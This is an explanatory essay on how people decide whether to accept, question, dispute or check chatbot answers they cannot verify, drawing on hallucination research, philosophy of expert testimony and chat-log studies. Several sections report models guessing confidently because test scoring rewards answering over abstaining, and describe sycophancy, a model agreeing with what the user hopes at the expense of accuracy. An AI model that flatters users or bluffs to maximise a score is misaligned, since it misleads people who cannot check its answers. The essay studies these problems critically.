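# How users decide whether to accept or challenge unverifiable claims from language models

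## What does it mean for a user to be unable to verify an answer?

People often have no practical way to check the answers they get from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They must then decide whether to believe the answer, dispute it, look for evidence elsewhere, or leave the question open. Several fields are relevant to that decision. Philosophers have long argued about when a layperson can reasonably trust an expert, psychologists run experiments on how people use advice, and computer scientists measure how often models are wrong and how their answers change when a user objects.

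Suppose an employee who spent 2025 working from a spare bedroom is filling in a US tax return on the night it is due. Knowing nothing of tax law, they ask a chatbot whether the home office deduction applies. The chatbot replies that it does, provided they use the room regularly and only for work. This careful-sounding answer is wrong because it applies the rule for self-employed people to an employee. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, self-employed people who meet such conditions may claim the deduction, but employees whose only pay comes from an employer could not claim it for any year from 2018 through 2025, even if they worked at home.

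Many people are in this employee's position. Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, reports an Adobe survey in which 26% of US workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes that year, up from 11% the year before. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026) reports that The New York Times tested four chatbots on eight fictional tax situations that same season, and they missed the refund or the amount owed by more than $2,000 on average. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* gives a milder verdict on three chatbots' answers to seven questions. Much was right, especially where the rule was black and white, but answers varied when the testers repeated a question, and the chatbots made assumptions about who was asking. Such an assumption could lead a chatbot to treat an employee as a freelancer. Stronger models have come out since,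 so the error rates are probably out of date, but the employee would still have difficulty spotting an error.

### Why a false answer can read as well as a true one

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers train the model on a large body of text until it can estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Many systems first search the Web and add the documents they find to the question. The basic procedure has no separate step that checks the finished sentence against the facts.

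Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why this procedure gets style right more reliably than facts. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot infer it if the text did not contain it, and 364 wrong dates would make an equally good sentence. According to the paper's main theorem, a model's error rate after this first stage of training is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. For isolated facts, this means the share of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong,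 even if the text contained no errors.

Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. It therefore does better by answering, however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. Yet o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Training models on people's ratings of their answers adds to the incentive to guess, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental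 Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all well formed but wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Wrong answers have become rarer, but they still occur. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall across professional fields, the leading model in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%, approximately. Some models are much less likely to guess. When Gemini 4 Carbon fails to give the correct answer, it states a wrong one only 4% of the time.

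### Four reasons why a user cannot check

A claim is unverifiable to a user when that user cannot check it with the skill, time and sources at hand, even if someone else could. For example, a user may be unable to check an answer to a tax question about a home office, though a tax adviser could do so in a minute.

Often a user could check an answer, but doing so would take too long. A chatbot's summary of a medical controversy may have forty citations, and checking them all would take a weekend. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking model answers in food science, notes that citations can require extensive review and that making evidence available does not ensure that anyone scrutinises it. When a model answers from its training alone, the user has no sources to open, which Sadeddine and colleagues call the "source barrier".

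Some users can't verify an answer because they lack the expertise, and a few extra days would not change that. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people in this position. They showed high school graduates problems from the entrance examination for India's elite engineering institutes, along with an AI's answers, and asked whether each answer was correct. The participants knew enough physics, chemistry and mathematics to follow an argument but not enough to solve the problems. Those who saw only the question and the answer judged correctly 53.8% of the time. Half the answers were wrong, so random guessing would have given about 50%.

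Some questions have no accessible record that could settle them. Kalai and colleagues use the example of unlisted birthdays; another is what two people said to each other at a meeting where no one took minutes. The model also depends on records, so it is usually no better placed than the user, and a specific answer to such a question should arouse suspicion for that reason alone. With the citations and the examination problems, the model may well have the right answer even though the user cannot confirm it.

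Users also can't verify a claim when nobody will ever know the outcome. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer. The chatbot predicts that a court would award less, the tenant settles, and no court ever rules on the matter. By contrast, someone who gets a wrong train time from a chatbot finds out on the platform. Researchers call this ground-truth feedback, meaning a reliable report after the event of whether the answer was right. Without it, the tenant could follow ten such predictions and never learn whether any of them was sound.

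These reasons overlap in practice. The employee with the tax return is short of both time and expertise. They also may not find out whether the deduction was lawful if the IRS never examines the return.

### Accept, challenge, check or withhold judgement

The employee can respond to the chatbot's "yes" in four ways. They can accept the answer, or defer to it, by believing it or acting on it without further scrutiny, for example by claiming the deduction on their tax return. They can challenge it by questioning or disputing it in the same conversation. A challenge that gives no reason, such as "Are you sure?", is a bare challenge. One that names another answer, such as "I thought only freelancers could claim this", is a counter-claim. They can make an outside check by getting evidence from somewhere other than that conversation, such as the IRS website or a friend who is an accountant. Or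 they can withhold judgement and treat the question as still open.

When a user challenges an answer, the new evidence comes from the same model that produced it, and a user who could not judge the first reply will often be no better able to judge the next. The challenge can still feel like a check. People also challenge an answer and then accept it, for example when the model repeats it with an apology for any confusion.

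A deadline makes it harder to withhold judgement. The employee can remain undecided about the law, but the tax return must either include the deduction or leave it out, and someone who believed the answer was "no" would also leave it out. Asking for an extension keeps the question open for longer but takes some effort.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Whatever route the user takes, the answer was right or wrong, and the user ends up accepting or rejecting it.

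| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting answers that are wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting answers that are right. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines both errors the same way. Withheld judgement is not a separate category. Whether it counts as acceptance or rejection usually depends on what the user eventually does.

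Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, but it is also harmful. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams playing with AI assistance, teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The two errors can differ sharply in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers ASHAs, India's community health workers. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer relies instead on her training, supervisors and peers, but if she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

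Published rates of over-reliance need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a user sees 100 answers, 80 of them right, and accepts them all. The user has accepted 100% of the wrong answers, but only 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that are wrong and call it false trust. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which over-reliance occurs only when a user starts with the right decision and abandons it for the AI's wrong one. This definition excludes people who already agreed with the AI. A plain count of acceptances cannot separate them from people who relied on it, a weakness that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) acknowledges. But the narrow definition cannot describe the employee, who had no answer to begin with, so the broader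 one is more useful for unverifiable claims.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises earlier findings that people with high trust in automation scrutinise its output less, while people with low trust dismiss correct information. Lowering users' general level of trust therefore reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and raising it does the opposite. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured this trade-off in an experiment where the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. It compared a plain display of the advice with one that added explanations and a breakdown by type of input.

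| | Plain display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| All decisions appropriate | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The total in the last row rises because participants with the richer display accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and most of the advice was right. The increase doesn't necessarily show progress, since a participant who accepted every piece of advice without reading it would have scored 75%.

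### Calibration and discrimination

Such results involve two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with a weather forecaster, an example they take from Dawid (1982). When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) stress in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that calibration does not guarantee discrimination.

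Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Ana is 80% confident in every answer, so she is perfectly calibrated, but she cannot use her confidence to identify the 20 wrong ones. Ben is 96% confident in 75 of the answers, of which 72 are right, and 32% confident in the other 25, of which 8 are right. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he can use his confidence to identify the answers more likely to be wrong. If each has time for 25 outside checks, Ben can check the answers he doubts and find 17 of the 20 errors, while Ana has to choose at random and can expect to find 5.

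A person can also discriminate between right and wrong answers without being well calibrated. Someone who assigns 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but their ratings still separate the two groups perfectly.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Ana scores 0.5 and Ben 0.875. In the best-known measurement, real users were much closer to Ana. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The participants' AUC was between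 0.59 and 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions they were also overconfident in the models, so their calibration was poor too. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes for users to find. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers reached an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the wording of the explanations did not convey to users.

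## Can it be reasonable to believe an answer one cannot check?

Someone who cannot judge an answer by reading it may still have good reason to believe it if they know something about where it came from. Patients, for example, believe radiologists' reports on X-rays they could not read themselves. Philosophers have written a good deal about when such belief is reasonable, mostly about human speakers. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

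### Believing an expert without having the expert's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from beliefs he holds without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could look into any one of them but does not have time to look into them all. In his example, an expert, A, has evidence for a claim. A layperson, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A does, such as A's years of studying the question. These reasons are not evidence for the claim, according to Hardwig, since learning about A does not strengthen the case for it. Yet he argues that B's belief is rational, even if B could not do A's research, judge its merits or understand it. Otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of its knowledge.

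Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not say how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but the expert has to decide whether it is a good one, because only the expert fully understands the methods. He allows laypeople to refuse to defer if they have grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. If even the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend belief or, where that is impossible, admit to choosing on a nonrational basis.

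A chatbot is harder to put in A's place. Hardwig calls people experts because of the inquiry they have carried out, and he holds that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In the home office case, lawyers and officials with that evidence have written about the deduction, and models learn from text like theirs. But the chatbot applied the rule for self-employed people to an employee, and none of those writers had evidence that the rule covers employees. The employee had good reasons to believe only that someone had good reasons for some claim about home offices, not for the claim the chatbot made.

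*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that the fact that a model's output derives from human testimony supports an answer only if the human practice of correcting claims against the facts survives training. The paper predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something or what would count against it.

A user could rely on a weaker reason, that the chatbot is usually right about questions of this kind. This drops Hardwig's requirement of inquiry and keeps only reliability. But the user still needs some way of knowing that the chatbot is reliable, unless it is reasonable to start from trust.

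### Does every speaker deserve some trust from the start?

Some philosophers think that hearers need no information about a speaker before believing them. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) traces this view to Thomas Reid, who held in 1764 that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe one another. In Tyler Burge's modern version, people may accept any claim that they understand and that is presented to them as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Reductionists reply that testimony gives knowledge only if the hearer has grounds for accepting it from perception or inference, not from other testimony.

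One argument for trusting what others say by default is that nobody has personally checked enough of it to establish that people are generally reliable. Another is that words could not have kept their shared meanings if most statements were false. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) doubts the first argument. Small children hear adults talk about the cat, or the toy under the piano, and can see that the adults see it too. That may be enough evidence that people mostly talk about what they know.

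These considerations apply poorly to chatbots. A child learns to trust speakers by watching them look at things, and nobody can watch a model do that. A model's words would also keep their meanings even if most of its statements were false, because human speakers established those meanings.

Goldman also shows that the default reason to believe a speaker can easily be lost. Someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a voice describing the passing traffic, and may reasonably believe it. They then open their eyes, see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, and no longer have that reason. A user who asks a chatbot for a stranger's unlisted birthday is in much the same position if they realise that the model has no record of it. With the tax question, the user cannot tell whether the model has a sound basis for its answer, because it has learned from plenty of relevant text but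 may not have used the right part.

Sperber and colleagues doubt that people trust by default. They propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, meaning alertness to the risk that others will misinform them. They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another enough to walk close together, but they also track where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive.

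An experiment by Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that people accept a statement before checking it. Participants read supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. In similar experiments, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. If people are more vigilant when a claim matters to them, they should be more careful with a chatbot's answer about their own tax return than with one about a stranger's.

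Users might still be careful about the wrong thing. Sperber and colleagues argue that people look for competence and benevolence in an informant, and that even three-year-olds prefer informants who have both. They regard dishonesty as the greater danger in human communication, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are but sometimes gain by misleading us. With chatbots, incompetence may well be the greater danger. The wrong answer about the home office needed no intention to deceive, and a user watching for bad faith would have found a polite and apparently helpful reply. Reputation also helps to keep people honest, since those who mislead people they deal with regularly tend to suffer for it later. A chatbot's developer may lose a customer over a false answer, but the model itself has no reputation to protect in the way a neighbour does.

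### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman leaves the dispute over default trust open and asks what a layperson can find out about a source. He imagines a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree and knows too little to choose between their claims. The novice might consider the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, and their track records, as well as whether other experts agree with them and how other experts appraise them.

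Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because they rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which the novice cannot assess. But if one expert in a debate answers every point and the other does not, this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it.

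Chatbots are an extreme case of this. A person usually has to study depreciation before writing three clear paragraphs about it, so clear prose is some evidence that a human writer knows the subject. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from a model, whose prose can be just as clear when the answer is wrong. Chatbot users also often have no second expert to listen to. If they dispute the answer themselves, they could lose the argument even when the model is wrong, because they know little about the subject.

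Agreement among experts is worth something only if they would have been less likely to agree on a falsehood. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should shift the odds on a claim *H*. On learning that expert *X* believes *H*, the novice should multiply the odds by

P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is true) ÷ P(*X* believes *H* | *H* is false).

If expert *Y* agrees, the novice should multiply again by

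P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

Suppose two tax advisers each say "yes" 80% of the time when "yes" is correct and 20% of the time when it is not. If a novice starts from even odds, one "yes" raises the probability that "yes" is correct to 80%. A second "yes" raises it to about 94% if the advisers work independently. But if the second adviser merely repeats whatever the first says, the probability stays at 80%. Even if the second adviser repeats the first's "yes" only 40% of the time, the agreement adds nothing as long as it is equally likely whether the first is right or wrong. The same reasoning applies when a user asks a chatbot the same question twice, or asks two models that learned from much the same text and may share errors. Few users know enough about the models to estimate how much more likely the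 second answer is to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong.

Appraisals by other experts include credentials such as degrees and licences. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a published test, such as the newspaper's trial of four chatbots on tax returns. Such a test gives users error rates, which most patients do not have for their doctors. But a test score is an average over other people's questions. Those questions may state all the relevant facts, whereas the home office answer went wrong because the user left out a fact and the chatbot did not prompt for it.

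Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model earns no fee for recommending a deduction, though its developer has commercial interests. The more unusual problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Readers can allow for an industry-funded researcher's bias because it is the same for every reader, but a sycophantic model favours whatever the particular user seems to believe or hope, and the user may take that for confirmation.

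Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can sometimes assess these records without expertise, because a statement that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later. Few people could work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that ordinary people lack. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can see whether a mechanic's repair worked.

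Users eventually find out whether some chatbot answers, such as train times, were right. The tenant who settled because of a chatbot's prediction will never find out whether it was right, and no number of correct train times shows that the chatbot is good at predicting judgments. A user's own record of a chatbot's answers may also make it seem more reliable than it is. The record consists mostly of answers that were easy to check, and facts that are easy to look up tend to appear in many documents, so models make the fewest mistakes about them. The record can also become outdated within months if the developer replaces the model.

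Goldman's verdict on the novice's prospects is "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether assessing rival experts in this way will reliably lead novices to better justified judgements.

### Why not weigh the arguments oneself?

Teachers often urge students to judge arguments on their merits instead of relying on authority. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that this is usually bad advice on controversial public issues for anyone who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. He compares three strategies. Credulity means finding out what most experts think and believing it. Scepticism means suspending judgement straight away. Critical thinking means assessing the evidence and arguments for oneself, giving no weight to who endorses them.

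When experts agree, critical thinkers who reach the same conclusion do no better than people who simply believed the experts. If they reach a different conclusion, or none, the mistake is probably theirs, since the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. When experts are divided, critical thinkers who end up undecided could have suspended judgement at the start, and those who form a firm view should distrust it, because better-informed people could not settle the matter. Huemer compares recommending critical thinking on such issues to telling a friend with chronic abdominal pain to ignore the doctors and make their own diagnosis.

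He adds that few philosophy professors would adopt a theory about the nature of morality because an undergraduate who had just taken a critical thinking course had carefully reasoned their way to it. If the method is too unreliable to convince the professor, it is hard to see why it should convince the student.

Huemer argues that a layperson's view deserves very little weight, and that people who compromise by combining their own assessment with an expert's are tempted to give their own too much. Suppose a source gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and a user, judging independently, gets 60% right. They will agree on 56% of the questions, and their shared answer will be right 86% of the time. On the other 44%, the source will be right 73% of the time. A user who always sides with the source will therefore be right 80% of the time overall, compared with 70% for a user who follows their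 own view in half of the disagreements.

The user's judgement is still useful in this example, because an answer the user disagrees with is more doubtful and so more worth an outside check. This works only if the judgement is independent, and a judgement formed by reading the model's explanation partly depends on the model.

Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, accepts that critical thinking is sometimes the wrong choice but thinks Huemer separates the strategies too neatly, because identifying the relevant experts and working out what most of them believe takes critical thinking. Novices sometimes think of a counterexample that the experts missed, and if everybody deferred, eventually nobody would have the skills to become an expert. Vaidya also rejects the medical comparison for issues such as gun control, which involve values as well as facts. A patient's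 recovery shows that the treatment was right, but moral advice has no comparable test. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) objects that critical thinking, realistically described, does not reject all reliance on authority.

Friedman, in *me vs huemer*, makes a more practical case for looking at the arguments. An expert's knowledge rarely covers a whole issue. A climatologist can predict temperatures but has no special knowledge of what warming will do to the economy. On politically charged subjects, experts may also suffer socially or professionally for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. And if most people believed whatever experts said, partisans would have a reason to control who counted as an expert. Friedman thinks laypeople can often catch a bad argument without technical knowledge. If someone says the death penalty does not deter murder because states with it have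 more murders, a reader can notice that high murder rates might have led those states to adopt it. Huemer replied in the comments that this is good advice for Friedman, but the great majority of people would get it wrong.

Most of these replies have little force in the tax case, where the question is factual and the experts agree. The employee would also do poorly working out the tax code alone. But credulity in Huemer's sense involves finding out what the experts think, and accepting the chatbot's answer falls short of that because the answer is at best an indirect and unlabelled report of expert opinion. The employee would follow Huemer's advice more closely by opening the IRS page on home offices.

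### Is a model a speaker or an instrument?

Arguments about testimony rest on the assumption that somebody is testifying. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) draws on a distinction, from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, between a mere source and an informant. A thermometer is a mere source. People check whether it is calibrated, but they do not ask whether it is honest or argue with its readings. An informant is a speaker whom people question, hold to standards and allow to retract a statement. *The Inconsistency Critique* claims that people in practice treat AI outputs as testimony, whatever those outputs fundamentally are.

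The distinction between an instrument and a witness affects whether it makes sense to challenge an answer. Asking a thermometer "Are you sure?" is pointless, but a witness may remember more when asked. A chatbot does reply, and sometimes changes its answer, but this is a meaningful retraction only if such changes make its answers more accurate. Only experiments can show whether they do.

Philosophers disagree about whether to extend the concept of testimony to machines. Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that devices that converse in ordinary language challenge theories built around human speakers. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea of "technological testimony". A master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, takes a middle position, arguing that philosophers should, where appropriate, treat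 an AI as if it were a human testifier without holding that it literally is one.

On the other side, *Grounding Without Corrective Control* holds that a model draws on human testimony but lacks the standing of a testifier, because it takes no responsibility for what it asserts. The paper also reports Ruyant's (2026) more radical suggestion that a chatbot's outputs are props in a game of make-believe. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models have any internal mechanisms for forming, holding or revising beliefs. On this view, a model is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The paper uses the term "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces judgement, so that users feel they have an answer without having evaluated it.

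Even if the sceptics are right, it may still be reasonable to believe a model's answers, just as it is reasonable to believe a thermometer. The sceptical view removes only the trust that a speaker might deserve from the start. Trust in an instrument has to be based on tests, and a thermometer that works well indoors may fail in an oven. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as an instrument therefore needs evidence that it is reliable on the kind of question they are asking.

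### Can a model be an authority?

An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone who is in a much better position than you to know about a subject and is able and willing to help you learn about it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adapts this definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger and argues that some AI systems meet it, for instance in reading medical images. Some accounts also require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange thinks these requirements are probably mistaken, since AI systems already seem to serve as authorities.

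*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that predictive accuracy can give an AI system genuine expertise. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models cannot be authorities if they cannot take responsibility or answer for their mistakes. Accountability does matter to users. A tax adviser who must answer for errors has a reason to avoid them, and the client may have some remedy. But for someone who just wants a true belief, accountability is only indirect evidence of reliability. An unaccountable source that is right 95% of the time would serve that person better than an accountable one that is right 80% of the time.

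If an AI system does qualify as an authority, a view called preemptionism implies that users should replace their own reasons with its verdict, since mixing in a worse judgement can only lower accuracy. Linda Zagzebski defends this view for human authorities, but Lange rejects it for AI. The system's answer may not take into account something the user knows, and its good record may lead users to assume that it does. The system also shows fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation or self-doubt, than a human expert does. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis will not understand why the diagnosis might be right.

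Lange prefers to treat the system's output as one strong reason among others. The user still defers by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference when the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has information that the system plausibly did not take into account.

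Users seldom know where a general-purpose chatbot's proven reliability ends. They can find it just as hard to recognise relevant information. The employee with the tax return knows that they work for an employer, which is the decisive fact, but the chatbot never asked about it. Someone who knows no tax law has no reason to think it matters.

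## How often do people accept, question or dispute an answer?

Judging by their next messages, users accept most answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that users had shared publicly, with chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers collect.

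A language model sorted the replies and excluded pairs in which the answer made no checkable claim or recommendation, or the user's message did not engage with one. Of the remaining 368,644 replies, 71.3% continued from the answer without visible objection. The other 28.7% showed what Biswas and Lin call scrutiny. The scrutiny rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat.

They divide scrutiny into "checking" and "challenging". Checking means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a rival answer, as in "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?". Challenging means saying that the answer is wrong or proposing a different one, and a message that does both checking and challenging counts as challenging. Checking requests go back to the model that gave the answer, so they are not an outside check. Both kinds are challenges in the broader sense, so "questioning" and "disputing"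 are clearer names. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" is questioning. A counter-claim is disputing, and so is a flat "That's wrong", although it gives no more reason than "Are you sure?" does.

One human reviewer checked 200 examples of each label and agreed with 92% of the disputing labels, 89% of the questioning labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Even if users had challenged the answer in every case mislabeled as accepting, they would still have accepted more than half of the answers.

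### What happens after a challenge

Biswas and Lin also recorded how users responded to one answer after accepting, questioning or disputing the one before it.

| Response to the previous answer | Accepts the next answer | Questions it | Disputes it | Other reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Questioned | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Disputed | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

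After disputing an answer, users accepted the model's next reply about 40% of the time and disputed it about 35% of the time. The records do not show whether the reply they accepted was better than the answer they had disputed.

Across all conversations, users who had just challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to challenge the next one, mostly because some conversations contain far more challenges than others. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference was slightly negative overall and 3.9 points in conversations with at least ten relevant exchanges. A correction for short conversations gave an estimate of 7.6 points.

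How often users challenge answers varies widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users challenged more than about 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 12.4% of those seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that people asking for technical help can get quick feedback. Someone who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error message knows within seconds that something is wrong and can paste the message into the chat, whereas the employee with the home office question gets no such signal.

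The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of how the user would respond. Biswas and Lin tried to predict whether users would accept, question or dispute an answer from eleven of its features, such as hedges, links and refusals, and reached an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is guessing. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.592, and combining everything they had measured reached only 0.621. Most features associated with more questioning were also associated with more disputing. Hedged answers were questioned and disputed slightly more often overall, but in conversations about technical help they were questioned more and disputed less. When people were seeking information, the ratio of disputes to acceptances was almost three times as high after a refusal. These are associations, and hedges may be more common when the question is hard.

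Fewer challenges do not mean better answers. In WildChat, users challenged 20.1% of the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 34.8% of those from a version of GPT-4o, a later and more capable model. Users may have given GPT-4o harder tasks, or they may have become more aware that chatbots make mistakes.

### Appeals to authority without links

Wording that invoked an outside authority, such as "research suggests" or a mention of experts, appeared in 31.9% of the answers. Only 1.33% contained a written web address, and answers that invoked an authority were hardly more likely than others to include one.

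The true gap is probably smaller. A reviewer checked about twenty answers that the software had flagged for invoking authority and found that only two thirds did so, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may also lack sources that users saw on the screen, since the ChatGPT and Gemini records had no separate field for them. Perplexity's records had one, but about 40% of its answers with citation-like wording still had no surviving link or source.

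When an answer says "according to the IRS" and links to the page, the employee can open it. Without the link, they have to find the page themselves or ask the chatbot for it. Biswas and Lin's data counts asking for the page as questioning the answer, so some of the scrutiny they found may come from people who had no objection and just wanted to read more.

### What a chat log leaves out

A log records what users type, which can differ from what they believe or do. Suppose the chatbot had correctly told the employee that they could not claim the deduction. If they confirmed this on the IRS website and then asked about another part of the return, the log would show that they had accepted the answer. If it had given the wrong answer, they might find the error on the same website and type "The IRS says employees can't claim this". The log would show the dispute but not the check behind it. If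 they found the error and closed the chat, the log would have no reply to count.

The same is true of the last answer in any conversation, which may well be the one the user acts on. The conversation also doesn't show doubts that the user never voices. The employee might distrust the answer, claim the deduction anyway because the return is due, and move on to the next question.

The labels also don't show whether the chatbot's answer was correct. A user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches a mistake, so the 28.7% measures neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. People who publish their conversations may not be typical either, as they might be more likely to share an exchange in which they caught the chatbot making a mistake.

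### What people say they do

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% selectively and 11% never.

These figures are compatible with the chat logs, because someone who looks up every answer on Google without mentioning it in the chat would truthfully say "always" in the survey and appear in a log as accepting everything. But the survey may overstate how careful people are. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 82% of the participants already knew about hallucinations. In a larger international survey they cite, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Some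 participants in the Ryser survey said they always verified answers but also admitted relying uncritically on the model's summaries.

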